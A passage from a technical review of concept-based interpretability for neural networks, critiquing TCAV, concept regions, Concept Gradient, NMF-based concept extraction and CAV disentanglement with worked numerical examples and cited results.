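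Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the pattern to the number of dimensions, because deeper layers in these networks are smaller and flat boundaries are harder to find in a smaller space. The result is therefore partly about narrow layers, where the problem of the square can arise. A wide layer may instead have more channels than there are training examples, in which case many flat boundaries fit those examples perfectly and some of them generalise badly. The bird data has 400 examples for 200 species, or two per species, so a linear classifier could do poorly even if a good flat boundary exists.

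The kernel classifier's high accuracy also doesn't show that the network has a common representation of a concept such as stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that belong unambiguously to particular classes. Near the end of a network, images of the same class lie close together, so a kernel classifier can succeed by learning which classes have the concept. It could learn an arbitrary grouping such as "tiger or cow" in the same way.

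The table shows how strongly two scores, TCAV and TCAR, computed at the last hidden layer, correlated with the true share of a class's images that have the concept. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with concept activation vectors, is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept's vector raises the probability of that class. TCAR is the share of the class's images whose activations lie inside the concept region.

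| Network | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because the true share is how often the concept is present, which TCAR estimates directly. TCAV instead measures how the prediction would respond to more of the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an error that TCAV links American crows with yellow wings, which crows do not have. But a step towards yellow wings could still raise the network's probability for "crow", for instance by lowering the probability of a similar species.

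For the heartbeats, TCAV could hardly have matched the true shares. With two classes and a single linear layer left before the softmax, a step along a fixed vector v changes the probability p of one class at the rate

p(1 − p)(α₁ − α₂) · v,

where α₁ and α₂ are the two classes' weights. The factor p(1 − p) is always positive and the rest is the same for every image. TCAV is therefore 0 or 1 for the whole class (unless the rate is exactly zero), even if only a tenth of the images show the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar observe that TCAV did not reflect the rarity of some heartbeat types, but this would happen however linear the code was.

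A fairer linear baseline for TCAR would be the share of a class's images that fall on the concept side of the linear classifier's boundary. The accuracy results suggest that TCAR would still do better, but probably by a smaller margin.

A linear boundary was enough in Crabbé and van der Schaar's own medical example. They trained a small, non-convolutional network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, then looked in it for the five grades doctors use to describe the disease. Their classifiers, which used a linear kernel, were 90 to 100 per cent accurate on new patients.

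### Concept Gradient

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of sensitivity but drop the fixed direction. Let f be the score for a class and g a detector for the concept, which may be non-linear. They define the effect of the concept on the score as

∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

With a single input, this is the chain rule. If a small change in the input raises the score at a rate of 6 and the concept at a rate of 2, the score rises by 3 for each unit of the concept. If g is linear, the formula matches the usual CAV sensitivity except for scale. If g is curved, the direction ∇g changes from one input to the next.

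Concept Gradient worked as intended on a small artificial problem. The correct effects were known because the target was a weighted sum of two concepts, each the sine of one input. The mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for CAVs at their best layer.

The main test used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. Bai and colleagues obtained g by copying the trained bird classifier, freezing its lower layers and retraining the upper ones to predict the attributes. They then ranked the attributes for each image by their effect on the prediction. Recall at 30 is the share of the attributes labelled as present that rank in the top 30.

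| Network | Concept Gradient | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| VGG16 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

These leads are 25 to 36 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives the gap between the best results as 6 per cent.

The retraining makes it hard to apply the result to the original network. f and g share only the frozen layers. Above those, the gradient of f passes through the original layers, while the gradient of g passes through layers retrained to detect bird attributes. The high recall shows that the frozen layers supply enough information for a few trainable layers to build good detectors, but not that the original upper layers had built them. When Bai and colleagues retrained only the final, linear layer, their method became equivalent to CAV and gave its worst results. The improvement thus depends on letting non-linear layers learn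 the concept labels.

Recall also counts every attribute that is present as important, although a network might recognise a crow by its bill and ignore its legs. One of Bai and colleagues' comparisons suggests that this matters. The figures above treat each concept separately, whereas a joint version of the formula estimates the effect of each concept while the other 111 stay fixed, which is closer to what people normally mean by a concept's own effect. On Inception v3, the joint version's recall was 0.31, compared with about 0.27 for picking 30 of the 112 attributes at random.

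Bai and colleagues correctly conclude that the separate calculation agrees better with human labels. But the score drops almost to chance when one controls for the other concepts, so it may have reflected how well a method detects attributes more than how well it measures their influence. The experiment is good evidence that non-linear detectors recognise bird attributes better than linear ones do, but much weaker evidence about how the classifier uses those attributes.

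### A non-linear factorisation

Concept regions and Concept Gradient both need labelled concepts, so neither can replace ICE or CRAFT. In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) challenge those methods directly by replacing NMF with a variational autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks. The encoder reduces each activation vector in several steps to a short list of numbers (32 in the main experiments), and the decoder expands the list back into an activation vector. Random variation during training makes similar lists more likely to produce similar activations. Because the decoder is non-linear, the rebuilt vector need not be a weighted sum of 32 fixed components.

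Akpudo and colleagues say they prove that a valid decomposition "should follow a non-linear reconstruction". They support this mainly by comparing how well each method preserves a network's predictions. The table gives this fidelity, in per cent, for ResNet50 with 32 components.

| Class | TraNCE | CRAFT | ICE with PCA | ICE with NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian kelpie | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
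| Chihuahua | 98.4 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 94.3 |
| Macaw | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Eagle | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 96.8 |

TraNCE leads CRAFT by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points on the dogs and trails it by 0.5 and 0.4 on the birds. PCA does best on the eagle. On Inception v3, TraNCE leads CRAFT on three of the four classes, by at most half a percentage point.

These differences are smaller than the 1.8 to 3.9 points that separate CRAFT from ICE with NMF on ResNet50, even though both methods rebuild activations as non-negative weighted sums. How a method selects and prepares its images evidently matters more here than whether it is linear. The paper also gives the kelpie value as 97.9 per cent in the table but 94 per cent in the text, a discrepancy far larger than the lead over CRAFT.

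A non-linear decoder can approximate a linear one and can also represent curved structure. If ResNet50's predictions depended heavily on such structure in its last layer, a well-trained autoencoder should have had clearly better fidelity. The near-tie suggests that 32 fixed directions are enough for these four classes. But it doesn't show that the activations are additive, because fidelity doesn't measure anything that pooling and the final weighted sum discard. Comparing how closely each method reconstructs the activation vectors of new images would test additivity more directly.

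TraNCE's explanations also remain linear in one important respect. With a non-linear decoder, raising one of the 32 numbers can change the activation vector in a direction that depends on the other 31. Akpudo and colleagues still assign each concept one fixed weight vector and approximate the activations by a product of amounts and weights, as NMF does.

### Concepts with several dimensions

An eye can be open or closed, brown or blue, seen from the front or from the side. If each variation changes the activation vector differently, one vector can describe an average eye but not the whole concept. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a linear subspace, which contains all weighted sums of one or more vectors and includes a single direction as the one-dimensional case.

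To find subspaces, the method expresses each activation vector as a combination of as few other activation vectors as possible. Vectors in the same subspace tend to appear in one another's combinations, so a clustering algorithm can group them. PCA then finds the main directions within each group. Unlike k-means, this method can assign two distant activation vectors to the same concept if they contain the same parts in different amounts.

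They also measure how much of a class's weight vector w the concepts cover. If w⊥ is the part of w that is perpendicular to all the concepts, the "completeness" is

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖²/‖w‖².

For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure, reaching a completeness of 0.5 took an average of 4.8 subspaces with 44.2 dimensions each, compared with 146.7 one-dimensional components for PCA.

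The subspaces give a shorter list of concepts but not a simpler description, since 4.8 concepts times 44.2 dimensions each is about 212 dimensions, more than PCA used. Completeness also doesn't show that a concept needs 44 dimensions. A single component pointing exactly along w would have a completeness of 1, because no part of w would lie outside it. PCA needs so many components because the directions in which activations vary most are not those the classifier weights most.

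The better evidence for subspaces comes from images. Vielhaben and colleagues removed the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, filled the gaps with plausible content and measured the network's accuracy. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, so the others added little. With subspaces at arbitrary angles, accuracy kept falling, and the method could distinguish a golden retriever's head from its fur. When the same subspaces were made perpendicular, they had the same problem as PCA. The experiment therefore supports allowing arbitrary angles between concepts more clearly than it supports giving each concept several dimensions.

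The number of dimensions also depends on how the network was trained. For station wagons, five subspaces reached a completeness of 0.89 on the original ResNet50 but only 0.49 on the version trained with the improved procedure, although both have the same architecture.

The formula A ≈ WM still works when a concept occupies a subspace of several dimensions, because the factorisation can use one component for each dimension. But each component may then represent only part of a concept. Three components for eyes could be three concepts or three dimensions of one concept, and the reconstruction error does not distinguish between these cases.

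### Concepts that lie on a curve

A single direction cannot represent some properties, such as orientation. If a curved line in an image keeps turning, it eventually returns to its original orientation, but a value along a single direction would keep rising.

Suppose four channels detect curves, and their responses peak at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees respectively. A curve at angle θ activates the channel tuned to angle θᵢ by max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)). At 0 degrees the activation vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), at 45 degrees it is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and at 90 degrees it is (0, 1, 0, 0). As the curve turns through a full circle, the activation vector follows a closed loop that passes through each channel's axis in turn.

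The strength of the curve still behaves linearly. If the channels respond in proportion to contrast, doubling the image's contrast doubles the activation vector and leaves its direction unchanged. Changing the curve's orientation rotates the vector. NMF would reconstruct this loop exactly with four components, one per channel. As with the real curve detectors in InceptionV1, one can count these as four concepts or as one concept with an angle.

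Treating the components as separate concepts can lead to mistakes. Two curves of strength 0.71 in the same patch, one at 0 degrees and the other at 90, add up to the activation vector (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). One full-strength curve at 45 degrees produces the same vector, so a person who reads the components one by one would report two weak curves in both cases.

### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a recent alternative to the linear view in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, based on their study of DINOv2, a transformer. They start from the linear view and look for signs that the model departs from it. Their version of that view is a = zD, where a is the activation vector, D is a dictionary of components and z gives the amount of each component. D must have far more components than a has entries, the components must be nearly perpendicular, and only a few of the amounts may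 be non-zero. Their dictionary had 32,000 components for 768 dimensions, with an average of 8 active at a time, and explained more than 88 per cent of the variance.

Several findings contradict this definition's requirements that few components be active and that they be nearly perpendicular. Three components, which track whether a patch lies at the left, right or bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. Many others overlapped more than random vectors would, and some came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. The sum a = zD could still be correct. A pair of opposite directions is a linear way to represent one scale from white to black, which a method that allows only non-negative amounts has to describe with two components.

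The number of dimensions a network uses to represent a concept can change with depth, as it does for position. In early layers, the vectors that best decode a patch's location spread over many dimensions, and one can recover the exact location. By the last layers, these vectors lie close to a two-dimensional plane, as if one direction represented horizontal position and another vertical position. One can no longer recover the exact location, but the remaining code is simple and close to linear.

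Fel and colleagues propose that a patch's activation vector is a sum of weighted averages, one from each active group of concepts. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures. Each group has its own set of landmark vectors, which are averaged using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The possible averages for a group fill a bounded region with the landmarks at its corners. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all vectors made by adding one point from each region.

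The landmark hypothesis limits how far a concept can be increased. On the linear view, a vector can move along the rabbit direction indefinitely, and each step means "more rabbit". If concepts are landmarks, the weight on "rabbit" cannot exceed 1. A vector pushed beyond that point no longer resembles anything the network produces, which could explain why strong interventions along a direction sometimes stop working or have the opposite effect.

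The evidence so far is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues say. They found that a straight line between the activation vectors of two patches quickly leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. A sparse linear code could produce the same result. If each patch uses about 8 components, the point halfway between two patches can use 16, and real patches may rarely use so many.

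They also reconstructed each image's activations as weighted averages of landmarks. With about 10 landmarks, the error was as low as the sparse autoencoder's. However, fitting the landmarks was easier because they fitted a separate set to each image, whereas the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images.

The theoretical argument is specific to transformers. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of several heads. Convolutional networks such as ResNet50 have no attention heads. The nearest equivalent is the average pooling at the end, but its weights are the same for every image.

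Even if convolutional networks did form such regions, their activations would still be weighted sums, and a factorisation with enough components could reconstruct them. The components would be landmarks, and each one's amount would have to be interpreted together with the amounts of the others in its group. ICE and CRAFT treat each amount as a separate quantity with no upper limit, so they would not capture that half a unit of "rabbit" means something different depending on whether the other half is "hare" or "fox".

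## Entangled concepts and components that are not unique

Even if every concept has a fixed writing direction and the vectors add up exactly, an explanation can attribute one concept's effect to another. This can happen when two concepts occur together in the images, because a method that learns from those images cannot separate them. It can also happen when their writing directions overlap, because a measurement of one concept then includes part of the other. Finally, the matrix of activation vectors may have several equally good factorisations, some of which have components that mix concepts.

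More varied images help separate concepts that occur together and may make a factorisation unique, but they cannot change how a trained network represents concepts.

### One matrix, several factorisations

Take a layer with two channels and three patches. Two different pairs of components rebuild the activation vectors without any error:

| Activation vector | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
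|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |

All the numbers are non-negative, so both pairs are equally valid NMF solutions. But every patch contains both components when they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while two of the patches contain only one component when they are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The choice of components also changes the explanation of a prediction, even though every patch keeps the same score. Suppose a class score weights the channels by 2 and −1. The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weights of 2 and −1, so the second counts against the class. The components (2, 1) and (1, 2) have weights of 3 and 0, so neither counts against it.

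*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) warns that this ambiguity also affects experiments, because the same change to a concept can change the activations in different ways. Here, adding one unit of the component that dominates the patch (2, 1) adds either (1, 0) or (2, 1) to the activation vector.

The ambiguity is easier to see if each activation vector is drawn as an arrow from the origin. All three arrows lie in the wedge between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Sums of two components with non-negative weights fill the wedge between them, so any two non-negative components whose wedge contains the data, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3), can reproduce it. With more channels and components, the wedge becomes a cone. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) uses this picture to explain why NMF solutions are not unique in general.

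The same point in algebra, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, put it, is that

WM = (WQ⁻¹)(QM)

for any invertible matrix Q. Without constraints, one factorisation therefore yields infinitely many others. Non-negativity rules out every Q that would put a negative number in either factor, but it may leave many. In the example, the Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns one solution into the other.

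This problem differs from that of an algorithm stopping at different solutions depending on its starting values, because even an algorithm that always found the smallest possible error would have to choose between these two. Rocchi and colleagues call such ambiguity a fundamental limitation of finding concepts without labels.

### Concepts that never occur apart

More images can determine the components. If we add a patch with activation vector (1, 0) to the three above, one component has to be (1, 0) or a multiple of it, because no other non-negative pair has that vector in its wedge. The other component could still be anything from (1, 2) to (0, 1). *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies cases like this, where only some of the components are unique. Adding a patch with the vector (0, 1) would determine the other component too.

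If two concepts always occur together, there are no such patches. For example, if every patch contains between one and two parts of the fur vector (0, 1, 3) for each part of the eye vector (2, 1, 0), all the activation vectors lie between (2, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 6). NMF could return those two vectors as its components, which would mean "eye with some fur" and "eye with more fur".

If the proportion of eye to fur never varies, the two concepts merge into one component. When every image has two parts of fur for each part of eye, every vector is a multiple of (2, 3, 6), and one component can rebuild them all. Asking for more components would not separate eye from fur, since the extra ones would capture other variation in the images. Labels would not help either, because classifiers for "eye" and "fur" would have the same positive and negative examples.

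### When NMF has only one solution

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) looked for conditions under which only one cone fits. They show that data without zeros always have many factorisations, because one can narrow the cone slightly and still enclose every point. The ReLU helps by setting many channel values to zero, but CRAFT's pooling can remove these zeros, because a channel's average over a crop is zero only if the channel is zero at every position.

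They then prove uniqueness for images built from parts, each of which can take several positions. Their theorem requires every part in every position to have a pixel that nothing else turns on, and the dataset to contain all combinations. Under these conditions, NMF recovers the parts up to order and scale.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF correctly found all 16 combinations of limb and position. But every drawing also contained the same torso, which violates the theorem's conditions, and faint copies of the torso appeared in several components. Each drawing shows each limb in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components, for example, reproduces every drawing without a separate torso component. Similarly, something that appears in every photograph of a class could be spread over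 components for other things.

For the theorem to apply to a convolutional network, with channels in place of pixels, each concept would need at least one channel that no other concept uses. This partly conflicts with the idea that concepts share channels, because they may share most of them, but the theorem does not cover a concept that shares them all.

*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a version of the condition that one can check on the data matrix itself. A factorisation into k components is unique if there are k patches and k channels such that each patch is non-zero in exactly one of those channels, a different one for each patch. The activation vectors of those patches are then the components. An eye patch (2, 1, 0) and a fur patch (0, 1, 3) meet this condition with channels one and three. The three patches at the start of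 this section do not, because they contain no zeros. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that most datasets do not meet such a strong condition.

A weaker condition does without pure examples. Write each patch as a list x of its k amounts. The patches are "sufficiently scattered" if their non-negative sums include every list with

x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖,

and if they also meet a technical condition that excludes borderline cases. With two components, this still requires a pure example of each. With three, it is enough to have six patches that each contain three parts of one concept and one part of another, in all possible pairings.

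According to Fu and colleagues, plain NMF has a unique solution if both the amounts and the components are sufficiently scattered, which requires zeros in both. With ten components, each must be absent from at least nine patches and leave at least nine channels unused. This minimum is easily met with thousands of patches and 2,048 channels, and random matrices with this many zeros are nearly always sufficiently scattered. But the zeros in random matrices are independent, whereas eyes and fur tend to be absent from the same patches. Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard.

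Fu and colleagues also showed how much the zeros matter by generating data from known factors and measuring how well different methods recovered the amounts. With 15 components in which 35 per cent of the entries were zero, plain NMF had a mean squared error of 0.0014. When the components had no zeros, its error rose to 0.13. A method that fits the smallest cone around the data had an error of 0.0006 in that case, because it needs scattered amounts but not scattered components.

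Choosing the smallest cone always favours one solution, but that solution may be wrong. For the three patches above, it selects (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the network represented its concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the method would return two blends of those concepts.

Real activations also never fit the model exactly. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* that ordinary scattering is not enough when the data contain noise, because a tiny disturbance can move the best solution far from the true components. They prove that the smallest-cone method approximately recovers the components if the patches are more widely scattered and the noise is small. The amount of noise their proof allows shrinks quickly as the number of components grows.

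On ResNet50's last layer, 20 NMF components left roughly a third of the squared length of the activations unexplained. That is too much to count as small noise, so the guarantees of these theorems don't cover the components that ICE and CRAFT return. Fel and colleagues' stability scores show that, in practice, NMF components change when the images do.

### Measuring amounts when components overlap

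Once the components are known, one still has to measure how much of each a new image contains. Dot products give wrong amounts when components overlap, as with the eye and fur vectors, and the error can be large. For example, the components (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length one. A position that contains one unit of the second and none of the first has the activation vector (0.6, 0.8), but its dot product with (1, 0) gives 0.6 as the amount of the first component.

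Non-negative least squares, which CRAFT uses, avoids this:

| Activation vector | Contents | Dot products | Non-negative least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | first component only | 1 and 0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | second component only | 0.6 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | one unit of each | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | no exact mixture | 0.2 and 0.76 | 0 and 0.76 |

The error can make the heatmap for the first component brightest where that component is absent. A position with three units of the second component and none of the first scores 1.8 on the first, while a position with one unit of the first and nothing else scores only 1.

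The dot product fails because it uses a writing direction as a reading direction. The correct reading direction for the first component is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for (0.6, 0.8). The second weight must be negative even though both components are non-negative. A later layer can also use negative weights, so overlapping writing directions don't necessarily prevent it from separating the components.

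Least squares gives a unique answer only if no component is a weighted sum of the others. This condition fails whenever there are more components than channels, as in many sparse autoencoders. *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that a decomposition into many overlapping components can rebuild the vector for a tiger image from "tiger" alone and leave "animal" at zero. The amounts then rebuild the vector but describe the image poorly, because a tiger is also an animal.

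### ICE's study with 157 people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people find some components easier to recognise than others. They asked participants to match a highlighted image region to one of five candidate components, each illustrated by five example images.

The 157 participants were recruited online and randomly assigned to nine groups of about 17, one for each combination of three methods and three settings. They practised on five images and were tested on 15 more. The target images came from the top 10 per cent for the component in question, so that it was clearly present.

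The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The last three columns are p-values, corrected for three comparisons. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Setting | NMF | Clustering | PCA | NMF vs clustering | NMF vs PCA | Clustering vs PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 0.159 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 | 0.019 | < 0.001 | 0.754 |
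| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 | 1.00 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat clustering only on Inception v3. Participants did not seem to notice how badly they did with PCA. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, they reported 78 per cent confidence with both PCA and NMF, although they were right only half as often with PCA. Researchers evidently need to test how well people understand an explanation rather than just ask whether it makes sense to them.

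PCA preserved the network's predictions best, so participants cannot have struggled with it because it discarded information the classifier uses. The methods differed in their choice of axes, as in the four-patch example, where PCA and NMF both rebuilt the matrix exactly but only NMF returned the eye and the fur. A fidelity score cannot distinguish between two such sets of components.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the axes, though. PCA's amounts can be negative, but the example images show only where a component is most positive. Because the sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, people may have seen the less recognisable end of some components. The study also did not compare different NMF solutions for the same class. People might match a blend of eye and fur as easily as a pure eye, especially if the two usually appear together.

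### Concepts that occur together in the images

Using labelled concepts avoids the ambiguity of factorisation, but concepts that often occur together can still be mixed. Suppose a network represents "necktie" as (1, 0) and "moustache" as (0, 1). Half of the images show a necktie. Of those, 80 per cent also show a moustache, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The mean activation with a necktie minus the mean without one is (1, 0.8 − 0.2), or (1, 0.6), so more than a third of the total weight is on the moustache direction. The mean difference for the moustache is (0.6, 1). These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88, although the network's own directions for the concepts are perpendicular.

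Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, compute concept activation vectors from means in essentially this way, up to 63.6 times as fast as by training a classifier. They show that the result equals that of Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, if the activations within each group vary equally in all directions. This condition can fail when concepts occur together. In the example, activations within the necktie group vary along the moustache direction, so Fisher's discriminant would give that direction less weight.

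*ConceptBasis* handles the problem by regressing the activations on all concept labels at once. Its example is an aeroplane direction that also captures sky, because most photographs of aeroplanes include sky. In the necktie example, a joint regression compares images that differ in neckties but not in moustaches, and returns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The regression needs some images in which one concept appears without the other. If neckties and moustaches always appeared together, their label columns would be identical and the regression would have no unique solution.

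Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested how co-occurrence affects CAVs. They call a CAV entangled with another concept if images containing that other concept score higher on it than images without. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes, four to an image, and trained small convolutional networks to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles". They made three versions of the data that differed only in how red and triangles were linked.

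When all combinations were equally likely, the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity became slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

The link between red and triangles also changed the explanations. A striped triangle can be any colour in the first two versions, so red should not matter. TCAV measures how often a step along a concept's CAV raises a class score. In the unlinked data, its values were high only for stripes and triangle, but when only triangles could be red, its value for red was also high. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably ignores red and that the TCAV score is misleading.

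This conclusion is plausible, but the perfect accuracy doesn't establish it. In that version of the data, everything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake on those images. Showing it red striped squares, which the training data excluded, would be a better test.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often point in partly opposite directions. They interpret this as the network encoding that an object cannot be both. But the way CAVs are built could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network represents three equally common colours as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean activation for red minus the overall mean is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its cosine with the same vector for green is −½. With six colours, the cosine would be only −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues found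 weaker opposition when they used more colours, as this calculation predicts.

The photographs chosen to illustrate a concept can entangle it with other concepts. The CAV for "sidewalk" in a ResNet50 was most similar to those for bicycle, road and hedge, and many of the example images of hedges showed a path or road beside the hedge.

A CAV also depends on the negative examples, the images without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for. With random images as negative examples, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the CAVs for opposite concepts became similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity only to the one for irregular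 vascular structures (0.11). This is probably because both used the same negative images, so both partly represented the presence of any vascular structure. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support an explanation. They recommend checking whether the similarities between CAVs are as expected before interpreting any TCAV score.

### Pushing directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, correct the CAVs after the network has finished training. They start from the regression-based CAVs of Pahde and colleagues, which estimate writing directions, and train all of them together with a penalty for overlap:

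L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the CAVs, so the entries of CCᵀ are their cosine similarities if the CAVs have length one. The penalty is zero when the CAVs all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The number α weights the penalty relative to L_CAV, the original error of fitting the concepts. A variant gives selected pairs of concepts a larger penalty.

They tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18 with two sets of images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as beards and neckties. FunnyBirds contains artificial birds, and they gave most beak types a matching tail 70 per cent of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to each other.

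To check that the new directions still detected their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The average fell slightly in most experiments. On CelebA with VGG16, AUROC rose most for the "pale skin" CAV and fell most for the "young" CAV. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave both perpendicular directions and good detection. Much larger values made AUROC drop drastically, because the penalty then outweighs the concept labels and almost any set of perpendicular vectors satisfies it.

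A direction can isolate its concept better and still have a lower AUROC. If beards and neckties often appear together in the test images, a beard direction that also responds to neckties will score higher than one that responds only to beards. Part of the drop for some attributes could therefore come from no longer using a correlated attribute. Testing on images without this correlation would show how much of the drop it explains.

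The more convincing experiments change activations and observe the effect. In one, Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" direction inside a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can turn changed activations back into a picture. Adding the original CAV produced a necktie but also moustaches and glasses, while adding the corrected one produced the necktie without them. The evidence is example pictures rather than a count.

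In the other experiment, the researchers added a false clue by stamping a date on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the rest. They also put a white box on half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the others. A VGG16 trained on these images learned to associate the date with blond hair, and performed poorly when every test image had a date. To remove the clue, the researchers subtracted each activation's component along the date's CAV.

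With the original CAV, this helped only slightly on the stamped images and considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the corrected CAV, the network did well on both. The drop in accuracy would be expected if the original CAV included some of the features that occurred with the date. By the same calculation as for neckties, the mean difference for the date includes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 units of the box, as well as some blond hair, so subtracting it also removes part of the evidence for blond hair.

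### When the network ties concepts together

Forcing directions apart is right only if the network represents the concepts as perpendicular directions. In the necktie example, co-occurrence produced (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Turning them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular restores the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Now suppose the images are balanced but the network represents a necktie as (1, 0) and a moustache as (0.6, 0.8). The mean differences are already correct, but the same penalty would turn the moustache to about (0.32, 0.95), which equals 1.19 moustaches minus 0.4 neckties. Adding this "disentangled" moustache to an activation vector would therefore partly remove a necktie. We can't tell from a high cosine similarity which of the two situations applies. Comparing the CAVs with a joint regression can help, because the regression corrects for co-occurrence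 but preserves real overlap.

A layer also has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Erogullari and colleagues assume that a layer has far more dimensions than concepts to separate. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case where this assumption fails, in which three independent concepts share two dimensions. They cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one affects the others. If a layer uses superposition, some overlap between concepts is part of its representation, and a method that removes that overlap describes a different representation.

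*ConceptBasis* combines both approaches. It merges synonyms and near-duplicates, estimates the directions by joint regression and trains them towards being perpendicular, which makes it harder to substitute one concept for another. The resulting vocabulary is tidier, but training the directions towards being perpendicular carries the same risk as any other penalty on overlap. Rotating all the directions together would not reduce the overlap, because rotation preserves the angles between them.

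Other recent work judges directions by their side effects instead of the angles between them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) changes the feature most associated with each known concept and measures how the odds of every other concept change. *SwordBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for images, using both CAVs and sparse autoencoders. For language models, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a direction that contains several concepts. Overlapping directions can pass a test of side effects if changing one concept leaves the others unchanged, and perpendicular directions can fail if changing one concept also changes others.

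Such tests still need examples in which one concept appears without the other. In Nicolson and colleagues' most extreme dataset, all triangles were red and nothing else was, so the network never had to distinguish colour from shape. Training did not require it to have a separate direction for each, even though one can define two perpendicular directions and call them "red" and "triangle".

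## Whether the network uses the components

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT fit their components to a layer's activations without checking how later layers use them. A reconstruction with a small error can therefore change the prediction substantially. Suppose an activation vector is (6, 3, 0.5) and a factorisation rebuilds it as (6, 3, 0). The squared error is about half a per cent of the vector's squared length, but if the classifier gives channel three a weight of 10, the class score falls by 5.

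The opposite can also happen, as with the harmless errors at ResNet50's last layer. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that the quality of the data could be read from the model's activations, but removing or adding that information did not change the direction the model predicted for the neutrino.

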